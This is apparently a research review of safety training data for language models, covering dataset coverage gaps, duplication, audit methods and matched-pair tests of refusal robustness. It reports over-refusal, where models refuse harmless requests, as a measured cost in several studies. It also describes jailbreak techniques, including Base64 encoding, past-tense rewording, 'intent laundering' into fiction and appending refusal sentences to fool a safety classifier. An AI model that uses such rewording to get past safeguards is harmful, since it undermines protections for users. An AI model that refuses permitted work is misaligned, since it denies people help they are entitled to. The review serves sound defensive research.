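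The source of the remaining refusals matters more than their share. Awadallah and colleagues had a model write variants of the harmful tasks in WebTailBench-Refusals, a benchmark of 111 tasks, with new wording and context. They then reported that Fara-1.5, which was trained on these variants, refused 100% of the tasks in the same benchmark. Because the test contains no held-out contexts, this result can't show whether the model learned something more general than the original phrasing, though it may well have. In a separate internal test, Fara-1.5 also refused direct harmful requests better than the previous model did.

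### What closed developers disclose

Companies that keep their models' weights private usually keep their safety data private too, and those that release the weights don't necessarily release the data. In 2024, *WildTeaming at Scale* described the safety training data of all frontier models, including those with open weights, as closed. Ghosh and colleagues make the same complaint about two open classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma.

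OpenAI has explained its safety training method in some detail. According to Yuan and colleagues, each safety prompt for GPT-5 belongs to a category such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy, and each category has a written policy. In the first stage of safety training, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a limited safe answer and a refusal that offers alternatives. This explanation covers how OpenAI wants the model to respond, but not which requests were used in training.

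The same paper describes its evaluation prompts in more detail. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic, and more than half concerned illicit wrongdoing, the category with most of the dual-use cases. If the training prompts came from similar traffic, they would resemble real chat requests much more closely than the public sets do. But the description of the training stages doesn't give the prompts' source, number, or breakdown by wording, language, number of turns and use of tools.

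Anthropic has said that its harmlessness data for Claude 4 was nearly all chat without tools, which suggests that at least one commercial dataset had the same gap as the public ones.

Outsiders can't tell from such accounts what share of a current commercial model's safety prompts are disguised or dual-use, how many come from real users, or how many involve a long conversation, a system prompt or an agent. They can't reliably infer this from published failure rates either, because a model may fail in contexts its training data covers or behave safely in ones it leaves out.

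### How the same requests keep returning

Many of the public sets share sources. BeaverTails took prompts from Anthropic's conversations, and WildGuardMix also drew on them, both directly and through two smaller sets. Aegis 2.0 drew on HH-RLHF, and Kim and colleagues drew on Aegis 2.0. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that remember personal details, using harmful questions selected from BeaverTails and four other existing sets. A question that a crowdworker typed to one of Anthropic's early models could therefore be used to test a model released four years later.

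Reusing prompts saves money, makes results easier to compare, and spares more people from writing disturbing material. But whatever an early set left out will also be missing from later sets that reuse its prompts, unless someone adds it. BeaverTails, for example, omits the later turns of the conversations it was taken from, so any sample of BeaverTails omits them too.

Having models write new prompts may not solve this, because developers usually guide the model with examples. Suppose a developer has 1,000 seed prompts, of which 950 are explicit and 50 disguised, and asks a model for ten variants of each. The new set has 500 disguised prompts, but they derive from only 50 ideas, and 95% of the set is still explicit. If the model tends to make a request's purpose clearer when rewriting it, the disguised share will fall.

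WildJailbreak avoids part of this problem because its tactics came from thousands of real prompts rather than a few researchers' examples. It has since become a common source itself. Kim and colleagues trained on it, *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) uses it in a study of attacks, and Saglam and Kalogerias used its 2,000 harmful test prompts to evaluate a defence on five models. Projects that rely on it share its restriction to single messages.

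Test results can also be inflated when training and test prompts derive from the same sources. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, found that evaluations of models used only a small fraction of the datasets available. When many developers train and test on prompts from the same few sources, a model can do well on a nominally separate test because it was trained on similar prompts. Removing exact duplicates would not prevent this, since reworded versions of training prompts would remain in the test.

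## Auditing a dataset for missing contexts

A developer can look for coverage gaps before training a model, using only the dataset and a sample of real harmful requests. The developer first decides which parts of the context to record, then has people or models label a sample of the dataset and counts the examples with each combination of labels. The developer then looks for repeated wording, compares the dataset with the real requests, and checks whether a superficial feature predicts the right answer.

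The audit should examine the final training data, which may contain less than the developer collected because pipelines like the one in *Safety for Whom?* drop some harmful prompts.

### Choosing what to record

A script can easily record some parts of the context, such as the number of turns in a conversation, the language, and whether a record includes a system prompt or tools. But labellers have to judge from the text alone whether a request is explicit, disguised or dual-use.

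The number of combinations grows quickly. Three kinds of wording, ten languages, three lengths of conversation, and the presence or absence of a system prompt and of tools give 3 × 10 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 360 combinations. Fifty examples of each would take 18,000 records. Splitting each combination into the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails would raise the total to 252,000.

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, studied this problem in ordinary tables of data, such as criminal records. They have an expert rule out combinations that cannot occur or rarely do. They also suggest a weaker requirement, with enough examples only of every pair of values rather than of every full combination. The example above has only 137 pairs, and each record counts towards ten of them, so a few thousand well-chosen records could be enough. However, the data could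 then cover disguised requests in Swahili, disguised requests through tools, and Swahili requests through tools, yet contain no disguised Swahili requests through tools.

An auditor who combines several datasets also has to reconcile their labels. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), a project on supportive refusals, grouped the risk labels of 16 safety datasets by similarity of meaning. Merging labels can hide distinctions, so the 31-field audit form in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) records each dataset's own harm labels word for word before converting them.

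### Labelling a sample and checking agreement

At least two people should label some of the same prompts independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 prompts and each calls ten of them disguised, but only five prompts are on both lists. They give the same label to 90% of the prompts. If each had picked ten prompts at random, they would have agreed on 82% on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

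When one label is rare, some researchers prefer Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at 50% for two labels and would give 0.80 in the invented example. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) uses it for this reason and reports 0.87 for two people and a model who labelled 1,050 prompt-and-response pairs, but one person marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other only 103. Cohen's lower figure seems more useful for a coverage audit, because the rare label is often the one the auditor needs to count. In the invented example, the two people agree on only five of the 15 prompts that either called disguised.

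Labels are also least reliable for disguised requests. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 WildGuardMix prompts that were hard for classifiers to label as harmful or harmless. Annotators wrote a sentence about what the user wanted and then judged the harm. Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.55. The new labels matched the originals for only 72% of prompts, and the mismatches were concentrated among adversarial prompts. The error rate across all of WildGuardMix is probably much lower, since these prompts were chosen to be hard. But 70% of them were adversarial, so an auditor counting disguised requests will encounter many similar prompts.

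*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates three causes of disagreement among labellers: mistakes in the task, such as judging the prompt when the instructions say to judge the answer; unclear rules; and differing values. Training the labellers or rewriting the rules can help with the first two. Where values differ, it is better to report both counts than to force a single label.

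A model can label far more records than people can, while people check a sample of its labels. Barmina and colleagues tried three models as judges of refusals. The best one reached kappas of 0.57 and 0.61 with two human raters, though on only 50 answers.

A random sample can easily miss rare contexts, just as it can miss rare harmful requests in a chat log. Finding disguised requests made through tools takes less work if a script first selects every record with tools and only those records are then labeled for wording.

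### Counting the combinations

Once the records have labels, the auditor can count them in a grid and compare the counts with those from a sample of real harmful requests. The numbers below are invented.

| Context | Training examples | Share of training | Real requests | Share of real | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, chat | 850 | 85% | 60 | 30% | 55 points |
| Explicit, tools | 10 | 1% | 30 | 15% | 14 points |
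| Disguised, chat | 130 | 13% | 70 | 35% | 22 points |
| Disguised, tools | 10 | 1% | 40 | 20% | 19 points |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% | 110 points |

If a context needs at least 50 training examples to count as covered, only the two chat contexts qualify. They account for 130 of the 200 real requests sampled, so contextual coverage is 65%, with a margin of error of about seven points either way.

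The answer depends on the minimum:

| Minimum examples per context | Contexts covered | Contextual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | All four | 100% |
| 11 to 130 | Explicit chat and disguised chat | 65% |
| 131 to 850 | Explicit chat | 30% |
| More than 850 | None | 0% |

Asudeh and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about 30 examples per group, or 20 to 50 for small subgroups. Any minimum in that range gives 65% coverage here. But the rule comes from statistics and survey research. A language model may need fewer examples, because it can generalise from related contexts, or it may need many more. An auditor should therefore report coverage at several minimums, as in the table, rather than one figure.

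Total variation distance does not require a minimum. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, here 110 / 2 = 55 points, or 0.55. It runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two sets have no context in common. A distance of 0.55 means that 55% of the training examples would have to move to another context to match the real mix.

The two measures can give different results. If the developer collected ten times as much data in the same proportions, every context would have at least 100 examples, so coverage at a minimum of 50 would rise to 100%, but the distance would stay at 0.55. For safety training, the count is probably the better guide to whether a model has been trained on enough examples of a context. A developer may have good reasons not to match the real mix, such as including extra examples of rare but severe harms.

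Labelling mistakes in a large group can hide a gap in a small one. If labellers wrongly marked 5% of the 850 explicit chat examples as tool use, the count for explicit requests through tools would rise from 10 to about 52. That context would then pass the minimum of 50, and measured coverage would rise to 80% even though no examples had been added.

It also helps to report each gap at the broadest level where it occurs. Asudeh and colleagues list a combination as a gap only if every more general version of it has enough examples. In this grid, the tool contexts have 20 examples in total, so with a minimum of 50, this method would report one gap, tool use of any kind, instead of two. Adding 40 examples to each tool context would close it.

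A large dataset can still lack positive examples for some of its own categories. The training data for *Jev-Guard* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions, has 377,930 audit records, but 172 of its category entries have no positive example.

### Looking for repeated wording

A grid shows how many examples cover each context, but not how different they are. A model would learn much less from a hundred disguised requests that all begin with the same story about a novelist than from a hundred that each begin with a different story.

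The simplest check is to count every word, every pair of adjacent words and every run of three, and rank each group by frequency. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter did this for the combined text of AdvBench and HarmBench, after removing common words such as "the" and instructions such as "write". The 40 most frequent sequences of each length included many triggering cues, such as "steal" and "commit identity theft". The phrase "without getting caught" also ranked high. A count of single words would have missed it, because none of its words is suspicious alone.

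Golchin and Wetter presented these counts as word clouds and did not compare them with counts from real harmful requests. An auditor with a sample of real requests can make that comparison. If a phrase appeared in 30 of every 1,000 training prompts but 1 of every 1,000 real requests, the dataset would overrepresent it by a factor of 30.

Word counts miss prompts that share an idea but few words. For these, auditors use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists when they are treated as directions in space:

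similarity(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

A similarity of 1 means that the directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

Golchin and Wetter compared every pair of prompts within each dataset, using a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They counted a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold. Of AdvBench's 520 prompts, over 11% were duplicates at a threshold of 0.99, over 45% at 0.95, and about 89% at 0.85.

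These percentages mean little without a comparison, since any collection on a narrow subject will contain similar texts. Golchin and Wetter therefore ran the same test on a random subset of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They matched the subset to AdvBench in size, because each item in a larger set is more likely to have a match. Nearly 94% of the maths problems were unique at 0.85. The gap is very large, but the comparison probably exaggerates it a little. GSM8K problems are short stories with their own characters and numbers, while an AdvBench prompt is typically one brief instruction and so has less room to vary. Short harmful requests from real users would be a fairer comparison.

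HarmBench had far fewer duplicates than AdvBench. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, 16% of HarmBench's prompts were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of a maths set of the same size. At 0.9 it had none, so when Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of duplicates, all 200 HarmBench prompts remained, while AdvBench shrank from 520 to 207. A model's score on the full AdvBench therefore gives extra weight to a few requests that appear many times.

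Removing exact copies would not solve this. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, standardised the text of three safety datasets and removed repeated prompt-and-response pairs and pairs with contradictory labels. This removed about 0.3% of the usable responses in a BeaverTails sample, 3% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 11% in Aegis 2.0. Kadadekar also kept all responses to the same prompt on one side of the split between training and test data, so that no test prompt appeared in training. An auditor could likewise keep each group of near-duplicates on one side of the split.

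Some near-duplicates are worth keeping. A matched pair may contain the same sentence in a chat and in a session with tools, and embeddings of the sentence alone would be identical. Removing duplicates only within a context, after labeling the records, is safer.

### Comparing the data with real requests

A grid can reveal only gaps in the dimensions the auditor thought to include. To look for others, the auditor can compare embeddings of whole texts, which requires no categories. One method is clustering, in which an algorithm groups nearby embeddings.

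Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, pooled prompts from five safety datasets, including BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. They embedded the prompts with MiniLM, reduced each embedding to two numbers so that they could plot it, and sorted the points into six clusters. They report a silhouette score of 0.470, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For each point, the score is:

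s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is the point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and *b* is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1. A point roughly half as far from its own cluster as from the next one (*a* = 5.3, *b* = 10) scores 0.47. An average of 0.470 therefore indicates moderately distinct clusters with some overlap.

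The score measures how separate the clusters are, not how many contexts they cover, so a dataset could form six perfectly separate clusters and have no examples with tools. The score may also overstate the separation, because Bennion and colleagues measured distances after reducing the data to two dimensions with a method that tends to pull similar points together. One of their tests gave five as the best number of clusters and another gave six, and they chose six partly because they expected more categories.

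The six clusters correspond to harm topics, such as privacy, weapons and self-harm. This is partly because Bennion and colleagues labelled the clusters by giving a model a few prompts from each and asking it to choose from Aegis 2.0's list of harms. The datasets also differed in prompt length, which is one aspect of context. The median prompt had 55 to 136 characters in three datasets and over 700 in the other two, one of which was WildGuardMix.

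A developer could audit a dataset by pooling its training prompts with real requests, clustering them, and comparing the share of each set that falls in each cluster. A cluster with 12% of the real requests and 0.5% of the training prompts would be worth reading. *RACC* (2026) applies a similar idea to test sets by measuring the share of predefined clusters that the tests reach. It also counts tests that fall far from every cluster centre, on the expectation that a model's behaviour is less certain there.

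#### Nearest neighbours

Clustering can hide a gap inside a large group. A more precise method finds the training prompt most similar to each real request and counts the request as covered if the distance between them is below a threshold. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare a generated test set with existing ones, defining distance as 1 minus cosine similarity.

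Measured coverage depends heavily on the distance threshold. The test set covers 29% of the AIR-Bench benchmark at a threshold of 0.4, 68% at 0.5 and 95% at 0.6. Its coverage of another benchmark, SOS-Bench, rises from 9% to 95% over the same range. An auditor could therefore get almost any result by choosing the threshold. It would be better to have people judge whether pairs of prompts share a context, and set the threshold at the distance beyond which most pairs do not.

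Lu and colleagues also adjust for near-duplicate requests by giving more weight to items whose neighbours are far away. Without this adjustment, if 900 of 1,000 requests are nearly the same, covering that one group yields a score of 90%. The weighting makes sense for a test set, where repetition is often an accident of how people wrote it. But in a sample of real traffic, repetition shows what users often ask for, so an auditor should report both the weighted and unweighted scores.

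#### Telling training prompts from real ones

The auditor can also train a classifier to predict whether a prompt came from the training set or from real use. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the procedure. The auditor takes equal numbers of prompts from each source, labels them by source, shuffles them, trains the classifier on one part, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two sources are alike, accuracy should be near 50%. With 400 prompts held back for the test, accuracy above about 55% is good evidence of a difference.

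The classifier's accuracy also puts a lower limit on the total variation distance. With equal numbers of prompts from each source, the best possible accuracy is (1 + distance) / 2. In the invented grid, the best classifier given only the context would label explicit chat "training" and everything else "real". It would be right for 85% of training prompts and 70% of real ones, or 77.5% overall, which equals (1 + 0.55) / 2. If a classifier given the full text reached 90%, the distance between the two sources would be at least about 0.8, and the grid would be missing some of the difference between them.

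A classifier may separate real users' prompts from model-written ones by differences that don't matter, such as typing errors, which model-written prompts seldom contain. The auditor has to find out what the classifier relied on, remove trivial differences such as punctuation, and run the test again. Matching the two samples by topic also helps, since otherwise the classifier may only learn that one source has more prompts about fraud.

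*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a related method for finding artificial prompts, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to detect whether a prompt looks like a test. The classifier flagged 37% of the prompts in one dataset about deception and 100% in another. The paper suggests that fewer prompts were flagged in the first dataset because they are short and resemble real situations.

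*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares 50 real Claude Code sessions with simulated sessions on the same tasks. A model saw each pair in both orders and judged which session was more realistic. Because both sessions had the same task, the model could not tell them apart by topic. This approach would suit an audit of agent data, where a whole session is hard to represent with one embedding.

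These comparisons depend on the sample of real requests. The ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues used came only from users who let OpenAI train on their data, and excluded temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Comparing a dataset with that sample could not show that the dataset lacks harmful requests about attached documents. Williams and colleagues also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's release period than between models, and suggest that recent traffic may be the best guide.

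### Where embeddings miss context

Embeddings capture a text's topic well, but they are less reliable for its purpose or manner, which an audit of context needs most. For example, the embeddings of "How do I steal a stop sign?" and "Why do people steal stop signs?" may be very close, although only the first is a request for help with a theft.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested embedding models on seven datasets about implied meaning, including what a speaker hints at and which side a speaker takes. A method that only counts words averaged 62% accuracy. Small embedding models, the type used in the studies of AdvBench and of the five safety datasets, averaged 65% to 70%, and larger ones built from language models reached 73% to 75%. Embeddings therefore capture some implied meaning, but the small models do only slightly better than counting words.

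Kadadekar found a similar problem when holding the topic fixed. The experiment used 1,743 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt. A score based on similarity to the average safe response ranked the safe answer higher in only 48.3% of pairs, about chance. The average mostly reflected what the responses had in common.

When Kadadekar used the same embeddings to subtract the average unsafe response from the average safe one and scored each answer along the resulting direction, the safe answer ranked higher in 73.1% of pairs. In the other tests of this kind, between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe responses were enough to recover most of the improvement. These results are about the safety of answers, but an auditor could try the same approach with context. The auditor could label a few hundred disguised and explicit requests, compute the direction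 from explicit to disguised, and use it to search the rest of the dataset for likely disguised requests.

Another remedy is to remove the topic before comparing texts. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, replaces the goal and any names in each text with placeholders, then instructs the embedding model to represent the text's rhetorical strategy rather than its topic. It also compares samples of equal size, because a larger sample will contain more variety by chance. This comparison helps check coverage results that might otherwise be circular. If a developer writes training data from a list of 20 disguises and then measures coverage against the same list, the result will be high even if real users rely on other disguises.

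An auditor who embeds only the user's message leaves out the system prompt, the tools and the earlier turns. Embedding the full record may not fix this, because embedding models have length limits. Kadadekar used MiniLM with a limit of 256 tokens, or word pieces, which would cut off most of a long conversation. The fields in the record are a better source than any embedding for the setting of a request.

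### Checking the labels for shortcuts

Even if a dataset covers every context, a model trained on it may learn to rely on some feature instead of the harm if that feature always appears with the same label. An audit can detect this by counting how often each label occurs with each common feature and looking for combinations with few or no examples.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited WildGuardMix, which developers use to train safety classifiers. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of the 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. The pattern probably arises because developers get the safe responses from models that refuse and the harmful ones from models with little or no safety training, so responses that combine a refusal with harmful content are very rare.

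A classifier can fit the data by learning that refusal language makes a response safe. The individual labels may well be correct, since a plain refusal is harmless. Feng and colleagues tested the effect of refusal language by adding refusal sentences to otherwise unchanged harmful responses. For 37.7% of the harmful responses in their test, at least one of three refusal sentences changed the WildGuard classifier's classification to "unharmful". Unrelated sentences did so for only 0.7%.

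Two classifiers trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it changed their verdicts in only about 5% of cases, close to their rates with unrelated sentences. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 added safe responses that vary more, for instance by explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative. This difference supports the training-data explanation but doesn't prove it, because the classifiers also differ in other ways. Smaller versions of the same classifier were generally more vulnerable, so the data is not the only factor.

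The shortcut can spread to safety fine-tuning data because developers use classifiers to filter that data. The pipeline from *Safety for Whom?* uses WildGuard to check refusals. If a model began an answer with a refusal and then helped anyway, WildGuard might accept the answer, and the next model would learn from it.

Fine-tuning data can contain similar shortcuts, such as a triggering cue that almost always comes with a refusal. Conversely, if a third of the chat records ended in refusals but only 20 of the 10,000 records with tools did, the model could learn that it should comply when tools are present.

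A similar check is to hide part of each record and see whether a classifier can still predict the label. Kadadekar found that a classifier given only the prompt could predict well whether the response was labelled safe. When the data included only prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, the classifier did little better than chance.

Uneven counts in a dataset show only that a model could learn a shortcut. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change the suspected feature while keeping the harm the same. Feng and colleagues did this with classifiers, and Golchin and Wetter did it by removing triggering cues from harmful requests.

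## Testing whether refusals survive a change of wording

Researchers use matched pairs to test whether a model fails on the disguised requests that its training data lacks. They ask the model for the same harmful help in two wordings and compare how often it complies.

### How a matched-pair test works

The researcher takes a request that the model should refuse and rewords it, keeping the harm. "How do I steal a stop sign?" might become "How do I get a stop sign off its post and into my bedroom?" The new version has no triggering cue, but an answer to it would still satisfy someone who asked the original question.

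People should confirm that the reworded request in every pair keeps the original's harmful aim, ideally without seeing the model's answers. Rewording can easily make a harmful request dual-use or harmless, in which case a helpful answer isn't a failure. The researcher drops the pairs in which the harmful aim was lost, sends the model both versions of the rest, and scores all the answers by the same standard.

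Suppose a model answers 200 invented pairs, once each:

| | Reworded: no harmful help | Reworded: harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| **Original: no harmful help** | 146 | 44 |
| **Original: harmful help** | 4 | 6 |

The failure rate rises from 5% (10 of 200) to 25% (50 of 200). Only the 48 pairs with different outcomes affect the difference, which is (44 − 4) / 200, or 20 points. The standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where *b* and *c* are the two counts of differing pairs and *n* is the total number of pairs. Here it is about 3.2 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about six points.

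A careless check of whether the reworded requests kept their meaning could cause a larger error than that. If 20 of the 44 reworded requests had lost their harmful aim, dropping those pairs would cut the difference from 20 points to 11.

The two versions may also differ in length or formality. One way to control for this is to test an edit that shouldn't affect refusals. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that models had refused and replaced one alarming word with a milder synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most two points.

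Another control is to try several phrasings. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) measured how a claim of legal authority at the start of a request affects refusals, then repeated part of the test with paraphrases of similar length and style. With a lawyer's introduction, one model refused 11 requests out of 200 in the first phrasing and 12 in the second, but another model's refusals rose from 34 to 57. The claim of authority increased refusals in every case tested, but the size of the effect could depend heavily on the phrasing. Researchers can also reword requests in steps, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) does with harmless requests, to see how much the wording must change before the model's behaviour changes.

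### Early evidence of mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues tested their idea of mismatched generalisation in 2023 with 32 harmful prompts, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, and about 30 ways of altering them. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 3% of the unaltered prompts and Claude v1.3 to none. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, the rates were 34% for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude. The most effective combinations of changes reached 94% and 84%, and they worked about as well on 317 prompts that the researchers hadn't seen while designing the changes.

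The researchers labelled the answers by hand and kept a separate category for cases where the model didn't understand. However, they counted any on-topic answer as a failure, even if it was inaccurate, so these rates probably overstate how often the models gave useful help.

Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt, even a harmless one. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. The model still failed to refuse harmful requests altered in many other ways, as one would expect if the training covered role play and the refusals didn't carry over to other contexts. But Wei and colleagues couldn't see the training data, and they describe the confirmation of their hypotheses as indirect.

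### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that a much simpler change was often enough. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. The stop sign request would become "How did people steal stop signs?" GPT-4 judged the responses, and by its judgments GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 1% to 88%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0% to 53%, and Llama-3 8B's from 0% to 27%.

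These figures count a request as a failure if any of 20 rewordings worked. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). GPT-4o failed on 57% of the requests at the first attempt, so repeated attempts explain only part of its increase. Its failure rate over 20 attempts also depended on the judge, and was 65% rather than 88% when the judge was Llama-3 70B.

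Putting a harmful request in the past tense can also change its aim, since a historian might ask the same question. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's o1 models, they noticed that many answers the judge counted as failures would have been less useful to an attacker.

Putting requests in the future tense had less effect than putting them in the past tense, with failure rates of 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper suggests two explanations, only the first of which is a coverage gap. Safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or models may treat questions about the past as more innocent.

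To see whether added examples would help, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense questions paired with refusals. The questions came from 50 of the harmful requests, and the other 50 were kept for testing. They mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation to limit over-refusal, which they measured on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Past-tense refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Failure rate in the past tense | Over-refusal |
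|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 2% mix is fairly good evidence of a coverage gap, because failures fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only three points. The further fall from 24% to 0% is harder to interpret. Every mix had the same number of past-tense examples, so the researchers got the lower rate by removing ordinary conversations, and the model became more likely to refuse in general.

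A useful control would be to fine-tune a second copy of the model on 394 present-tense refusals. If past-tense failures fell as much in that copy, the lack of past-tense examples in the training data would not have been the problem.

### Removing the triggering cues

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter tested whether refusals depend on the triggering cues they had counted in AdvBench and HarmBench. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request so that it implied its harmful aim without openly negative or sensitive language. After removing near-duplicates from AdvBench, they compared ten models' answers to the original and rewritten requests. They also used StrongREJECT, a set they had not drawn on when designing the method.

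| Test set | Requests | Mean failure rate, original | Mean failure rate, rewritten once | Range across models, rewritten once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 80% to 96% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 71% to 89% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 74% to 97% |

Every model's failure rate was much higher on the rewritten requests than on the originals, in every set. The original scores also poorly predicted which models would do well on the rewritten requests. On HarmBench, GPT-4o tied for the lowest failure rate on the original requests (0.5%) but had the highest on the rewritten ones (89%). When GPT-5.1 could revise its unsuccessful rewrites over several rounds, every model's failure rate reached at least 90%.

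Golchin and Wetter conclude that these models refuse mainly because of triggering cues, and that developers' alignment methods probably depend on similar cues. The experiment supports the conclusion about what models respond to better than the one about how they came to respond that way, but neither follows directly from the table.

#### Wording or fiction

The rewriting replaced openly negative language and moved the request from the real world into an invented setting. Golchin and Wetter treat real people and institutions as possible triggering cues in a harmful request, so for them both changes remove such cues. But a model might refuse a neutrally worded request about the real world and answer the same request about a game, in which case the fictional setting would matter more than the missing cues.

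They do address the worry that the model's advice in fiction might be harmless because it applies only inside the story. An answer counted as a failure only if it was practical in the real world with reasonable adjustments. On average, 98% to 100% of the unsafe answers met this condition.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of wording. They took harmful prompts that models had refused and replaced only the most alarming word, without adding a fictional setting. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 points across eight open models, while a classifier's harmfulness score for the answers rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Triggering cues therefore affect refusals on their own, but the effect was far smaller than in *Intent Laundering*, where average failure rates rose by roughly 70 to 85 points.

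The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues changed one word, left any other cues in place, and used different models, none with more than 27 billion parameters. Models, not people, checked whether the synonyms kept the meaning. For about a quarter of the prompts, no synonym would keep the meaning without naming the harm. This suggests that removing every cue from a request often requires a larger change, such as a description or a different setting, rather than just replacing words.

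An experiment with four versions of each request could separate the two effects. The failure rates below are invented.

| | Real setting | Fictional setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Cues kept** | 4% | 50% |
| **Cues removed** | 20% | 88% |

With these results, removing the cues would add 16 points in a real setting and 38 in a fictional one, while fiction alone would add 46. *Intent Laundering* measured only the top left and bottom right cells, so its results would be the same even if nearly all the increase came from fiction.

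#### One model as writer and judge

GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, so if it was wrong about whether a rewrite kept the original aim, it could repeat that mistake when scoring the answer. Golchin and Wetter partly guarded against this by having GPT-4o describe the original harm for each request. They told the judge to rate an answer as safer if it didn't address that harm, so a rewrite that lost the original aim should have counted against the attack.

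Golchin and Wetter also had three human experts rate 100 of the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality, while the experts agreed with one another 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality. This is only partly reassuring, because if 85 of the 100 answers were unsafe, a judge that called everything unsafe would also reach 85% agreement. Golchin and Wetter chose not to report Cohen's kappa because it is less informative when most answers have the same label.

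The experts rated answers, so their ratings don't directly show whether each rewritten request kept the original's aim. A matched-pair test also needs to check this, particularly for requests that a novelist or game designer might send.

#### Different scoring before and after

An answer to an original request counted as a failure if the judge rated it unsafe. An answer to a rewritten request also had to be practical, which would tend to understate how much rewriting increased the failure rate. However, the practicality test made little difference. On AdvBench, 88.16% of the answers to rewritten requests were unsafe, and 87.54% were both unsafe and practical.

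The judge also got different instructions for the two sets. For rewritten requests, the instructions described the harm to look for, which may have helped the judge find harm in an answer that looked innocent. Using the same instructions for both sets would have been easy, but the difference in scoring is unlikely to explain much of an increase this large.

#### Training data and reasoning

Golchin and Wetter did not see the training data of any of the ten models. They infer that developers' private data and tests probably have the same flaws as public test sets, because a method based on those flaws worked on models from many developers. This inference is plausible, but the same results could occur if a developer had trained on many disguised requests and its model still treated fiction as a reason to help.

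Golchin and Wetter also ran the models with little or no reasoning: they set Gemini 3 Pro to low reasoning effort, switched reasoning off for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used a non-reasoning version of Grok 4. They say the task doesn't require advanced reasoning. But some developers train models to think about whether a request is harmful before answering, so the results may overstate how often those models fail in normal use.

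### Newer models under rewording

In the newest open models, refusals still depend partly on individual words. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, including some from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and found that changing the wording can also increase refusals. When they added an unrelated alarming word to the end of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered, refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points.

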